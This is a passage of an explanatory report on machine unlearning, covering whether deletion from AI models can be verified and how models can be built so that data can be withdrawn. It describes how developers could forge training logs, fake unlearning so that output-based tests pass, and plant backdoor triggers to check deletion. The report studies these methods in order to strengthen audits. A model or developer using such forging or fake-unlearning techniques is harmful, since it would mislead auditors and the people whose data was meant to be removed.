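The comparison with a search engine is limited because a developer chose the data and trained the model itself. Google was pointing to pages that other people had published, and the people concerned could still ask those publishers to act. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model that retains someone's personal data may be subject to the right to erasure even if a filter keeps the data from users. The Council has proposed amending the GDPR so that suppression is sometimes enough, which suggests that the member states don't regard suppression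 as equivalent to erasure under the present rules.

Whether suppression is enough also depends on the complaint. If the violinist objects to fake pictures of herself, an effective filter gives her most of what she wants, while retraining without one portrait may not help at all. If she objects that a company used her picture without permission, a filter doesn't address her complaint. Retraining without that picture would, even if the new model could still draw her from pictures she had allowed the company to use.

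Copyright law creates a similar division between suppressing text and removing it. Suppression can prevent new infringing copies, and a US court might accept it for that purpose if tests show that it works. Each failure could still expose the developer to damages. Under the Munich ruling on song lyrics, the memorised text in the parameters is itself a copy. A filter leaves that copy in place, and so does an unlearning method whose effect disappears when someone compresses the model.

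## Whether deletion from a model can be verified

The developer writes to the violinist that it has removed her portrait from its image generator. She can type her name into the generator and check the pictures, but if it never reproduced the portrait before, she can't tell from the results whether the developer changed anything. An auditor, such as a data protection authority, sees only what the developer chooses or is legally required to show.

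| | What they can see | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The violinist | The letter and the generator's pictures | Everything about the model and its training |
| An auditor who can query the model | The model's answers, perhaps with probabilities | That the answers come from the model under audit |
| An auditor with full access | The parameters and the training records | That the records are genuine and complete |
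| The developer | Data, records, and parameters from before and after | That its unlearning method works |

A dishonest developer could do nothing and send the letter anyway. It could also do only part of the work, block only the prompts the violinist is likely to try, or show the auditor a cleaned model while the old one keeps serving customers. An honest developer could be mistaken, because many unlearning methods leave some of the data's influence in the model. An audit therefore has to establish both that the developer carried out a procedure and that it removed the portrait's influence.

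### Why the parameters can't settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an auditor could hold every parameter of the finished model and still be unable to tell whether the developer deleted anything. The argument has four steps:

1. Training software repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises. It then moves the parameters a little way against the average gradient.
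2. The batch affects the model only through that average. Two batches with the same average gradient produce the same new parameters.
3. If every batch that contained the portrait has such a substitute without it, training with the portrait and training without it can end in the same model.
4. An auditor who sees only that model can't tell which of the two took place.

A model with one parameter, w, shows how a substitute works. Its loss on a number x is the squared distance (w − x)², so the gradient is 2(w − x). Here are two batches with no number in common:

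| Batch | Gradients at w = 5 | Average | w after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 4 and −8 | −2 | 5.2 |
| 5 and 7 | 0 and −4 | −2 | 5.2 |

Both batches have a mean of 6, so they give the same average gradient for any starting value of w. If someone asks the developer to delete the 9, the developer can record the batch as "5 and 7", leave the model unchanged, and pass any check of the arithmetic. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

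An auditor might demand a training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the parameters before and after it, and rerun some of the steps to check it. Researchers first proposed such logs to expose people who steal a model and claim to have trained it. A thief has only the final parameters and would have to invent the whole log, but a developer that wants to avoid deleting someone's data already has the real log and would need to replace only the batches that contained that data.

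Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that used the unwanted image, their software drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose result was closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced parameters within about 10⁻⁶ of those recorded. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the software could choose from only a sixtieth of the dataset.

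Large batches make forging easier because gradients averaged over many examples resemble one another. If single gradients vary around their mean with total variance σ², the average of b of them has at most a σ²/(bε²) chance of being ε or more from that mean. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for 10,000. The averages of two large batches are therefore likely to be close to the mean, and so to each other.

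The same technique could help a developer deny that it ever used a work. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could respond to a positive membership test with a forged log, which the paper calls a "proof of repudiation".

The argument establishes only that parameters don't always reveal their training history. If the generator returns the portrait nearly pixel for pixel, it retains the portrait, whatever the log contains. The general proof also gives the developer unusual freedom to choose the batch size and draw new examples without limit. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown what the forgeable datasets look like, and they present the digit experiment as a first result.

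Their conclusion that an auditor must examine the unlearning procedure would have support even if forging were impossible. Unlearning is formally defined in terms of probabilities, and an auditor can't determine those from a single set of parameters, just as nobody can tell from one roll whether a die is fair.

### How good a forgery has to be

An auditor who reruns a correctly recorded training step rarely gets exactly the recorded parameters. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics cards don't always add in the same order. The auditor therefore has to allow for some error, and a forged batch passes if its error is within that limit.

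Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both kinds of error on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest reruns differed from the record by about 10⁻⁶ at most. Existing forging methods did much worse:

| What the developer replaces | Number format | Forged error, relative to honest error |
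|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format | About 100 times as large |
| One example in the batch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same to 10 times as large |

To hide one portrait, a developer has to replace only one example in each batch, so the lower two rows are closer to the violinist's case. Forgery also comes closest to passing in those rows. But the portrait appears in every pass through the training data, so the developer has to forge a step each time, and one bad step is enough to expose the forgery. Suliman and colleagues found the largest errors where the model's loss on the example was high, as it often is early in training.

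The error an auditor measures also depends on its hardware. With settings that fix the order of operations, Suliman and colleagues got exactly zero error when they reran a training step on the same type of graphics card. Baluta and colleagues have therefore argued that auditors should accept no error at all, which would expose every existing forgery. But when an honest step was rerun on a different card under the same settings, the error reached 10⁻⁶. An auditor that allowed only 10⁻⁸, the usual error on its own card, would reject an honest developer that had trained on a different one.

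An exact forgery would fool even the strictest auditor. Creating one for the one-parameter model required only simple arithmetic, but for a network with 5.7 million parameters, the forger must match 5.7 million gradient values. The substitute must also be a valid image, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a proper label. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact forgery may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies the same difficulty geometrically by bounding the volume of data that can reproduce a given gradient within a chosen error.

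These results make forging less of a practical threat to an auditor who has the complete log, the data and suitable hardware. They don't help an auditor who has only the parameters. Checking every step also takes about as much computation as the original training, and the experiments used models far smaller than Stable Diffusion.

### Planted backdoors

Users can test for deletion without a log if they prepare before training. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) proposes that a small share of users, called "privacy enthusiasts", each alter some of the pictures they contribute, for example by setting four pixels to a fixed value, and give the altered pictures a wrong label of their choice. A classifier trained on these pictures learns a backdoor, so it tends to give the chosen label to any picture with the same alteration.

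The user later requests deletion and submits n new pictures with the same pixels. If the backdoor is gone, the chosen label should appear only as often as chance would produce it. The user accuses the developer if at least k of the n pictures get that label. When each picture gets it with probability p, the chance of an accusation is:

Pr(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

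C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of n. Suppose p is 10% after an honest deletion from a model with ten labels, and 80% if the developer has done nothing:

| Pictures submitted (n) | Accuse at (k) | Honest developer accused | Idle developer cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 20 | 9 | 0.006% | 0.01% |

Twenty queries therefore give strong evidence against a developer that did nothing, provided the answers are independent. Twenty almost identical pictures would give less evidence than the table indicates. The test is much weaker at detecting partial deletion. If unlearning reduces the backdoor's success rate from 80% to 30%, the developer passes the same 20-query test about 89% of the time.

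If a model fails the test, the trigger still works. But a developer that discovers the trigger can train the model to ignore those four pixels and change nothing else, so a pass can't confirm that the user's ordinary pictures have lost their influence. A pass also doesn't show that the developer honours requests from people who planted no trigger.

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) list the need to alter data before training as one limit of earlier verification methods. Methods with this requirement cannot help the violinist, whose portrait went online unmarked. The photographer could plant triggers in future work, but he would be poisoning his own pictures, and a developer's filter might discard them. An image generator also has no fixed list of labels, so he would need a trigger that does not depend on one.

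### How a developer can deceive a test

Most tests are weak because the developer supplies the evidence. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways a developer could pass verification while keeping the information it claims to have removed. One gets around tests of the model's behaviour, and the other gets around checks of retraining records.

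*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can fake deletion from an image classifier. The provider changes the model's answers to match those expected after a deletion, but leaves the internal processing that produced the old answers as it was. Tests based on outputs wrongly confirmed the deletion 97.0% of the time when the request concerned a whole class of pictures, and 97.7% when it concerned individual pictures.

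Zhou and colleagues therefore compare activations instead of answers. Their auditor runs the original and the unlearned model on the deleted pictures and on similar pictures that the developer was allowed to keep. The auditor uses four measures to check how far the activations have moved and whether each picture still has the same neighbours. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles which pictures count as deleted, to see how large a difference arises by chance. The model passes only if at least two of the four measures show a change concentrated on the pictures that were really deleted.

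This audit was correct for 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of requests about individual pictures, and it detected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It requires both versions of the model, a sample of the retained data and a system that reports the activations truthfully, but not the parameters or the training log. Zhou and colleagues leave open how an auditor would know that the model it examined is the one customers use.

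Failing this audit is evidence that the developer changed nothing specific to the deleted pictures. If the model passes, something specific to them did change, but the change may not amount to removal. RMU, for example, changes a model's activations for unwanted text without reliably removing the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues did not test RMU.

Audits that use membership tests have a different bias. They overestimate how much a model has forgotten, even when the developer is honest. The auditor counts a deleted example as forgotten if the test classifies it as data the model never saw. But Sun, Wei and Zou (2026) prove in *SMI* that unlearned examples occupy different positions among a model's features from examples that were never in the training data. Because a membership test learns only to distinguish trained from untrained examples, it can classify unlearned examples as never seen even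 though they resemble neither group.

### What statistical audits can reject

Statistics suits the formal definition of unlearning, because auditors can test its limits, ε and δ, on samples. Let P be the distribution of results after unlearning and Q the distribution after retraining without the forget set. The hockey-stick divergence is the largest violation in any set of results R:

H = max over R of [P(R) − e^ε · Q(R)]

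Unlearning meets the definition if H is at most δ for both P against Q and Q against P. Suppose a certain result occurs 30% of the time after unlearning and 10% of the time after retraining. If the developer claims an ε of 0.1, H is at least 0.30 − e^0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.19, so a claimed δ of 0.01 is false. For δ to be zero, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses observed differences between the two distributions to find a lower bound on ε. Such an audit can show that a developer's claimed ε is too low, but it can't confirm the claim, because the auditor may have missed the set R where the distributions differ most.

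Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, automate the search for differences between two sets of samples. Their method estimates a witness function, which shows where the two underlying distributions differ. It uses kernels, which measure how similar samples are, to find differences of many shapes without the auditor specifying one beforehand. The method covers a family of divergences, including the hockey-stick, and the experiments show that different divergences detect different local differences.

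Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes the aim of an audit as finding statistically significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test can be too sensitive for unlearning, because even properly conducted training runs vary, and with enough samples the test will detect differences unrelated to the deleted data. Ribero and colleagues therefore add a relative test, designed to separate real failures of unlearning from safe variation.

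A test of this kind may find no difference because the auditor has too few samples. With 100 samples from each side, chance could easily explain a result appearing 12 times on one side and 10 on the other, though the underlying rates may still differ. A direct comparison with retraining also requires a retrained model, and few developers who chose unlearning to avoid the expense of retraining would have one.

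Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, avoid that requirement. Their framework takes its inspiration from the idea of a proof of ignorance, and needs neither a retrained reference, nor large numbers of shadow models trained for comparison, nor any change to the original training. They applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets:

| Type of method | Result of the audit |
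|---|---|
| Retraining | Can unlearn effectively |
| Fine-tuning | Can unlearn effectively |
| De-optimisation, which works against the original training | Fails, and makes the model worse |
| Methods based on the curvature of the loss | Fail, even with a formal certificate |

Ye and colleagues also report that the framework resists fake unlearning and extends to large language models. The certificates in the last row of the table are mathematical proofs, but such proofs rarely cover ordinary neural networks. A method can also satisfy its certificate but fail an audit that measures something else.

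Fine-tuning passed this audit, but in experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, further training typically failed to remove targeted poison. Ye and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning could work even when the target data stayed in the original dataset. That makes sense if the audit measures what information a model appears to contain, but it would not satisfy a violinist who objects to any further use of her portrait.

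### What an audit reveals about other people

A model's answers depend on all its training data, so an auditor who asks about the violinist may also learn about other people. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that this is unavoidable for some models. In their setup, the developer makes only a fraction η of the required change, where η ranges from 0 (no change) to just under 1. The auditor follows the rules but is curious about the retained data, and can only query the model and see its probabilities with some random noise added.

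The auditor can make two mistakes. It passes a partial deletion with probability α at most, and rejects a complete one with probability α′ at most. Its curiosity advantage, β, measures how much better than guessing it can tell whether some other example, z, is in the retained data. When the dataset is large and the number of queries is fixed, the result is approximately:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′)

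κ = [|ρ| / (1 − η)] · (strength of z's pull on the parameters / strength of the forget set's pull)

The number ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the forget set's effect on the parameters aligns with z's. To detect a partial deletion, the auditor looks for answers that change when the parameters move in the forget set's direction. If z moved the parameters along the same line, its presence in the training data changes the same answers. The auditor could choose queries that avoid this overlap only if it already knew the retained data.

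In experiments where the forget set was up to a tenth of the data, κ was about 0.2 for the most exposed examples. If both error rates are 5%, β is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An auditor who starts with even odds could correctly judge 59% of the time whether such an example is in the data. For most examples ρ was close to zero, so the lower bound on the leak is also close to zero. Another photograph from the violinist's concert would probably be more exposed than an unrelated landscape.

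The factor 1/(1 − η) means that an audit reveals more about other people when the deletion is nearly complete. If a developer completes 90% of a deletion, the remaining difference is faint, so the auditor must query the model more closely to detect it and learns more about everyone else in the process. Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve this trade-off, because the auditor can average the noise away with more queries.

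The proof covers only models with a convex loss, and Tang and colleagues checked it on logistic regression with two-dimensional data. They then tested for the same pattern in neural networks, which no proof yet covers, using 128 models trained on shopping records and 32 image classifiers. Ten random queries were enough to distinguish a deletion that was 10% complete from a full one. With more queries, the auditor made fewer errors and could infer more about retained examples, as expected from the theory.

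How much the leak matters depends on who audits. A data protection authority can often demand the training data anyway, so it gains little from inferring part of that data. If everyone who requests a deletion could run an audit, the harm to others would be more serious.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes separating auditors' access from that of ordinary users. It tested eleven existing methods and found none that combined effective forgetting, good general performance, resistance to membership tests and a clear signal for an auditor. After unlearning, its own method adds a gap between deleted and retained examples that auditors can see but ordinary users cannot. This protects retained data from outsiders, but not from the kind of curious auditor considered in Tang and colleagues' proof. Because the developer creates the gap, the auditor still needs a reason to believe that the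 unlearning took place.

Deletion can endanger other people's privacy even without an audit. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions. The attack works even if the developer retrains perfectly every time, which is the standard auditors usually want developers to meet.

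### Cryptographic proof of the procedure

If an auditor has to check the procedure, the developer could prove mathematically that it followed one. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes such a protocol, which would apply to the violinist's request roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to its dataset by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the data. The string doesn't reveal the pictures, but changing one pixel would change it.
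2. The developer trains the model and publishes a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computer program ran correctly on certain inputs. Anyone can check that the parameters came from the committed data without repeating the training.
3. When the violinist requests deletion, the developer runs its unlearning program and proves the update in the same way.
4. The developer also proves non-membership, meaning that the portrait is not in the new dataset. It uses a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before, to show that the portrait has stayed out since the request.

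A developer that skipped the unlearning procedure could not produce valid proofs without breaking the cryptography. A valid proof is stronger evidence than any statistical audit because it confirms that the procedure ran. Whether the procedure removed the portrait's influence depends on the unlearning program. If the developer retrains from random parameters, the proof establishes exact unlearning for the committed files. If it uses an approximate method, the proof shows only that the method ran, and some of the portrait's influence may remain.

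The researchers implemented the protocol for retraining and two approximate methods, and others can substitute different programs. They tested linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks, and found that verifying unlearning added little overhead to verifying training. The main obstacle for a large model is therefore the training proof, which has to account for the whole computation. Thudi and colleagues expected verification of training to be too expensive for ordinary users, and suggested that a regulator could bear the cost.

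An alternative that needs less computation is trusted hardware, where a protected part of a chip runs the unlearning program and signs the result. As Xu and colleagues point out, the guarantee then depends on the hardware. The violinist would therefore have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

Proofs alone don't rule out forging. A developer could search privately for batches that imitate the portrait's effect, commit to those, and prove truthfully that it trained on them. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system built on proofs that keep the data secret, defines this as a game that the developer wins by finding a batch without the deleted data whose gradient is close enough to that of a batch with it. The two batches need not be the same size. Thudi and colleagues suggest also controlling where training data comes from. But a developer has much less reason to forge if it must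 prove every step with the substitute batches, because that takes as much computation as honest retraining, plus the search.

The larger problem is that the proof covers only exact copies. If the newspaper resized the photographer's picture or saved it again, its copy has a different hash, so the developer can prove that the photographer's file is absent while the same portrait remains in the dataset. A paraphrase or translation of a deleted article would also count as a different item. To rule out such versions, the developer would have to prove that it searched for near matches. That requires choosing a similarity threshold, a problem that opt-out registries also face.

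Many developers begin with a model that someone else has already trained. If the portrait was in that earlier training data, its influence can remain in the parameters the developer started from, even if the developer has a valid proof covering the later training.

A proof also covers only one set of parameters. A company may have trained several models on the same dataset, and people may have downloaded earlier versions. Even with a single service, the violinist can't tell whether her prompt goes to the model in the proof or to the one that model was meant to replace. She would need another proof with every picture, showing that the committed parameters produced it.

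Deletion is harder to verify after distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to cut running costs. If the larger model was trained on the portrait, the portrait can still influence the smaller one through those outputs. A proof that the portrait is absent from the smaller model's dataset would be correct even if that dataset contained a near-copy generated by the larger model. To remove the influence, the developer would have to retrain the larger model without the portrait, generate the outputs again and retrain the smaller one. An auditor could confirm this only if the commitment recorded which model had produced each item in the dataset.

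## Building models so that data can be withdrawn later

Deletion is hard to carry out and to verify mainly because ordinary training mixes every example into the same parameters. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding before training to leave out data for which consent was refused, keep data that may be withdrawn in a separate store or module, or limit how much any one item can change the parameters.

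### Applying today's refusals to old crawls

Common Crawl keeps pages it collected before a site began to refuse AI crawlers, and developers can train on them without breaking the robots.txt rules that applied when it collected them.

The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, applied later refusals to earlier pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the procedure:

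1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to two large collections of crawled pages, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. They downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach.
3. If a site blocked at least one AI crawler on their list, such as GPTBot or CCBot, they removed its content from all crawls between 2013 and 2024. A wildcard block counted too.

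This removed about 8% of the tokens in English and 4% of those in other languages. The third step gives site owners more protection than a court might. If a site blocked only GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, the Apertus team treated it as refusing all AI training. In the HowardsHome case, the Amsterdam court did not treat a list of named crawlers as covering other companies.

The filter works by domain, so it misses copies on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of filter on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared 50 consecutive words with a *New York Times* page. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the text. The Apertus team also kept pages from any site whose robots.txt file was unavailable. The photographer's small site may not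 have been among the two million domains.

A retroactive filter also needs a current list of opt-outs. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, includes training data up to April 2026, but its developers reused the robots.txt list from January 2025 (Swiss National AI Institute, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, 2026). If a newspaper began refusing AI crawlers in February 2025, the filter would have left its older pages in the training data.

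Apertus 1.5 also trained on pictures, where the filter covers less. The summary names two image datasets that the developers filtered using robots.txt, removing only sources already on their list. It lists another image dataset, a selection of 12 million pictures from LAION, under a permissive software licence. A dataset's compiler can license its own table of links that way, but not other people's photographs.

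### Using only openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. This is closer to opt-in, because authors who choose an open licence have agreed in advance to broad reuse. Nobody has to check for a refusal, but the dataset is much smaller. At about four bytes per token, it contains roughly two trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the first Apertus models.

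Open licences make later withdrawal harder when they are irrevocable, as Creative Commons licences are. An author who regrets choosing one can stop offering the work under it but can't cancel the rights of people who already have a copy. But open licences don't affect the violinist's data protection rights.

### What respecting opt-outs costs

Developers might resist filtering out opted-out sites if it made their models worse. Fan and colleagues tested whether it does by training two models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One used all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other used only pages from sites that had not opted out by January 2025. On ten common tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. A third model, trained on the filtered data without pages from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

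These averages show no general loss, but the tests could easily have missed one. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which has two possible answers per question and on which it scored 57.5% against the unfiltered model's 52.2%. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, which has five possible answers per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Removing sources can't lower scores much when models perform this poorly.

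The researchers did find losses on more specific tests. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead language models. The clearest loss was in medicine, where several large publishers refuse crawlers. To measure it, the researchers took filtered models and added refused medical pages to the data for the last part of training:

| Total training | Test | Without refused medical pages | With them |
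|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | Biomedical research questions | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 100 billion tokens | Public health and science claims | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Biomedical research questions | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Public health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The medical pages helped more after longer training, which suggests that leaving them out could hurt commercial models more, but Fan and colleagues did not test larger models. The Decoder reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus generally scores below leading open-weight models, but those models differ from it in many ways besides filtering, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering is the reason.

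Filtering also partly achieved what publishers want. When the researchers prompted the models with the openings of *New York Times* articles, the filtered model's longest word-for-word overlap with the rest of the article was about 8% shorter. The filtered model also answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly, 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

### Keeping documents in a retrieval store

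A developer can keep a document out of a model's parameters and still let the model use it by putting it in a retrieval store. The store holds documents as short passages, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question into a similar list, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's prompt. If a newspaper withdraws an article, the operator deletes its passages and their index entries, and the software can't retrieve them from the next question onward.

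This works only if the model never trained on the article. As with deleted chat histories, the operator also has to delete any summaries and saved answers made from the article.

A store works better for facts than for skills. A model can look up the date of a concert, but it can't learn to solve equations just by finding a few pages of mathematics. If a developer wants to withdraw data used to teach skills, it needs to train on that data in a way it can reverse.

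### Detachable modules

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train a separate part of the model on each owner's data. They start from a public model with seven billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward layers, which process one token at a time, and trains only the copy. The rest of the public model stays frozen, so every owner's module learns to work with the same fixed partner. The developer then combines the modules, and a router chooses which of them process each token:

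y = Σ pᵢ · Mᵢ(x), over the k highest-scoring modules

Here x is the list of numbers for the token, Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and pᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The router calculates each module's score from a row of numbers used only for that module. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its module and row, without retraining anything. SISA also separates data, but it divides the data at random, whereas FlexOlmo divides it by owner.

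Shi and colleagues compared a version built from four datasets with models trained in other ways, on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all data, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all data, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

By the last comparison, separation lowers performance by 3.7 points and makes the model take more computation to run. The full version, with eight modules, uses 20 billion parameters for each token, almost three times as many as the public model has. When the researchers removed the news module from that version, it got worse at writing news but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

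Shi and colleagues say that removing a module completely removes its data, though an optional step slightly weakens that guarantee. To improve the router, they train a classifier to find public documents that resemble each owner's private data, then use those documents to adjust all the router's rows. The private data therefore influences the shared router through the choice of documents, and a trace of that influence can remain after the module is removed. The developer can skip this step, which lowers the score from 47.8 to 46.7, or repeat it after each withdrawal. The step used five billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to train one module.

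Copies are a larger problem. If a Reddit user pasted the newspaper's article into a post, the article may remain in the Reddit module after the newspaper's module is removed. A module can also only be removed as a whole. Removing one article while keeping the rest of the newspaper's archive would require retraining that module, which took 50 billion tokens in these experiments.

While a module remains in use, people may be able to extract data from it. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations of each. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, and the mathematics module's own model reproduced 1.6%. The public model, which had not been trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1%, probably because some openings have only one natural continuation. The researchers recommend differential privacy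 for owners who can't accept this risk.

### Limiting the influence of each item

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one item in its training data. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one item. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible models:

Pr[training on D gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in R] + δ

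The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. The formal definition of unlearning has these two conditions, but here the model meets them as soon as training ends. If someone then asks the developer to delete one item, the developer can leave the model unchanged and still satisfy the definition for that ε and δ. Any further unlearning only has to remove an influence that is already limited.

The usual method changes each training step in two ways. The software shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the sum before averaging over the batch of B examples:

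g = (1/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise]

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Google model with one billion parameters. At each step, the noise added to each parameter was typically about 0.61 times the largest contribution any one sequence could make to the whole model's update. This noise hides the effect of one sequence but not a pattern that thousands of sequences share. The method required very large batches of about 518,000 sequences each. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, a large number for its size. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* post, the noise also makes training less stable.

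VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Leaving δ aside, a result that would occur 1% of the time without a given sequence in the training data can occur at most 7.4% of the time with it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the sequence was included could become at most 88% sure by studying the model. This limit is loose, but much less leaked in practice. Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no exact or near-exact continuation. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

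**The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition.** If an item appears k times, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε at 2, the factor is 7.4 for one copy, about 3,000 for four and 1.2 million for seven. VaultGemma's data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If someone trained an image generator with the same guarantee for each picture, the violinist's portrait, which appears four times, would have much weaker protection than a picture that appears once. To protect her as a person, the developer would have to know which pictures show her and limit their combined effect.

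The cost in quality is much larger than the cost of respecting opt-outs:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, without differential privacy) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private models' weaker performance on trivia is hard to avoid, because a model that barely depends on any single document can't learn a fact that appears in only one.

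A model trained with differential privacy may state a fact wrongly instead of leaving it out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims about AI topics were correct. The share fell to 33.8% with ε at 16 and to 31.6% with ε at 8, the stricter setting. The original model, which had never trained on these articles, got 32.9%, so the extra training at the stricter setting did not measurably improve accuracy. Private training spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

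Developers can limit the damage by applying differential privacy only to this later training, but the privacy guarantee covers only the later data. If the original model memorised a patient's record, private training afterwards doesn't remove it.

Apertus uses a protection against memorisation called Goldfish loss, which needs less computation but has no comparable guarantee. The software omits about one token in 50 from the training target, so the model is not trained to predict it. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to omit, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. In tests with models of up to eight billion parameters, this greatly reduced word-for-word recall and hardly affected quality. But a copy with small changes can have different gaps, and the model still learns what the passage is about.

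### Records and the next training run

To honour a refusal, a developer has to find every copy of the item and know which models trained on it. A dataset manifest makes this possible. For each item, this list would record the source address, the collection date, the licence or opt-out signal at that time, a fingerprint of the content, and any summaries or captions made from it. The developer would also record which version of the dataset each model used.

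With such records, the developer can keep a withdrawal list and apply it before every new training run. The list should contain fingerprints of the withdrawn items as well as their addresses. Otherwise, the photographer's request would remove his own copy and leave the newspaper's. The developer also has to start the new run from parameters from before the model was trained on the withdrawn item.

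Developers can reduce the computation needed for such a restart by training last on the data most likely to be withdrawn. Fan and colleagues added medical data only during the last 100 billion of 1.7 trillion training tokens, and the model still benefited. If a developer had a temporary licence for that data, it could save the model's parameters just before adding it. When the licence ended, the developer could return to the saved parameters and repeat about 6% of the training. Data that nobody is likely to withdraw, such as public-domain books, could go first.

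Outsiders rarely see these records. The EU's Code of Practice includes a standard documentation form, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), but the AI Office receives the items meant for authorities only on request. Apertus is an exception, since its developers publish links to the datasets and the code that prepares the data. But AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside assessment, gave the official training summary grades of C and C+, with a very low score for its account of scraped data. A photographer may learn more by searching the datasets than by reading the summary, but needs the skill and storage to do so.

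### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't recall parameters after publishing them, and many people will have built their own models on them. This also applies to FlexOlmo's modules, since anyone who has downloaded the news module can keep using it after the publisher withdraws its data.

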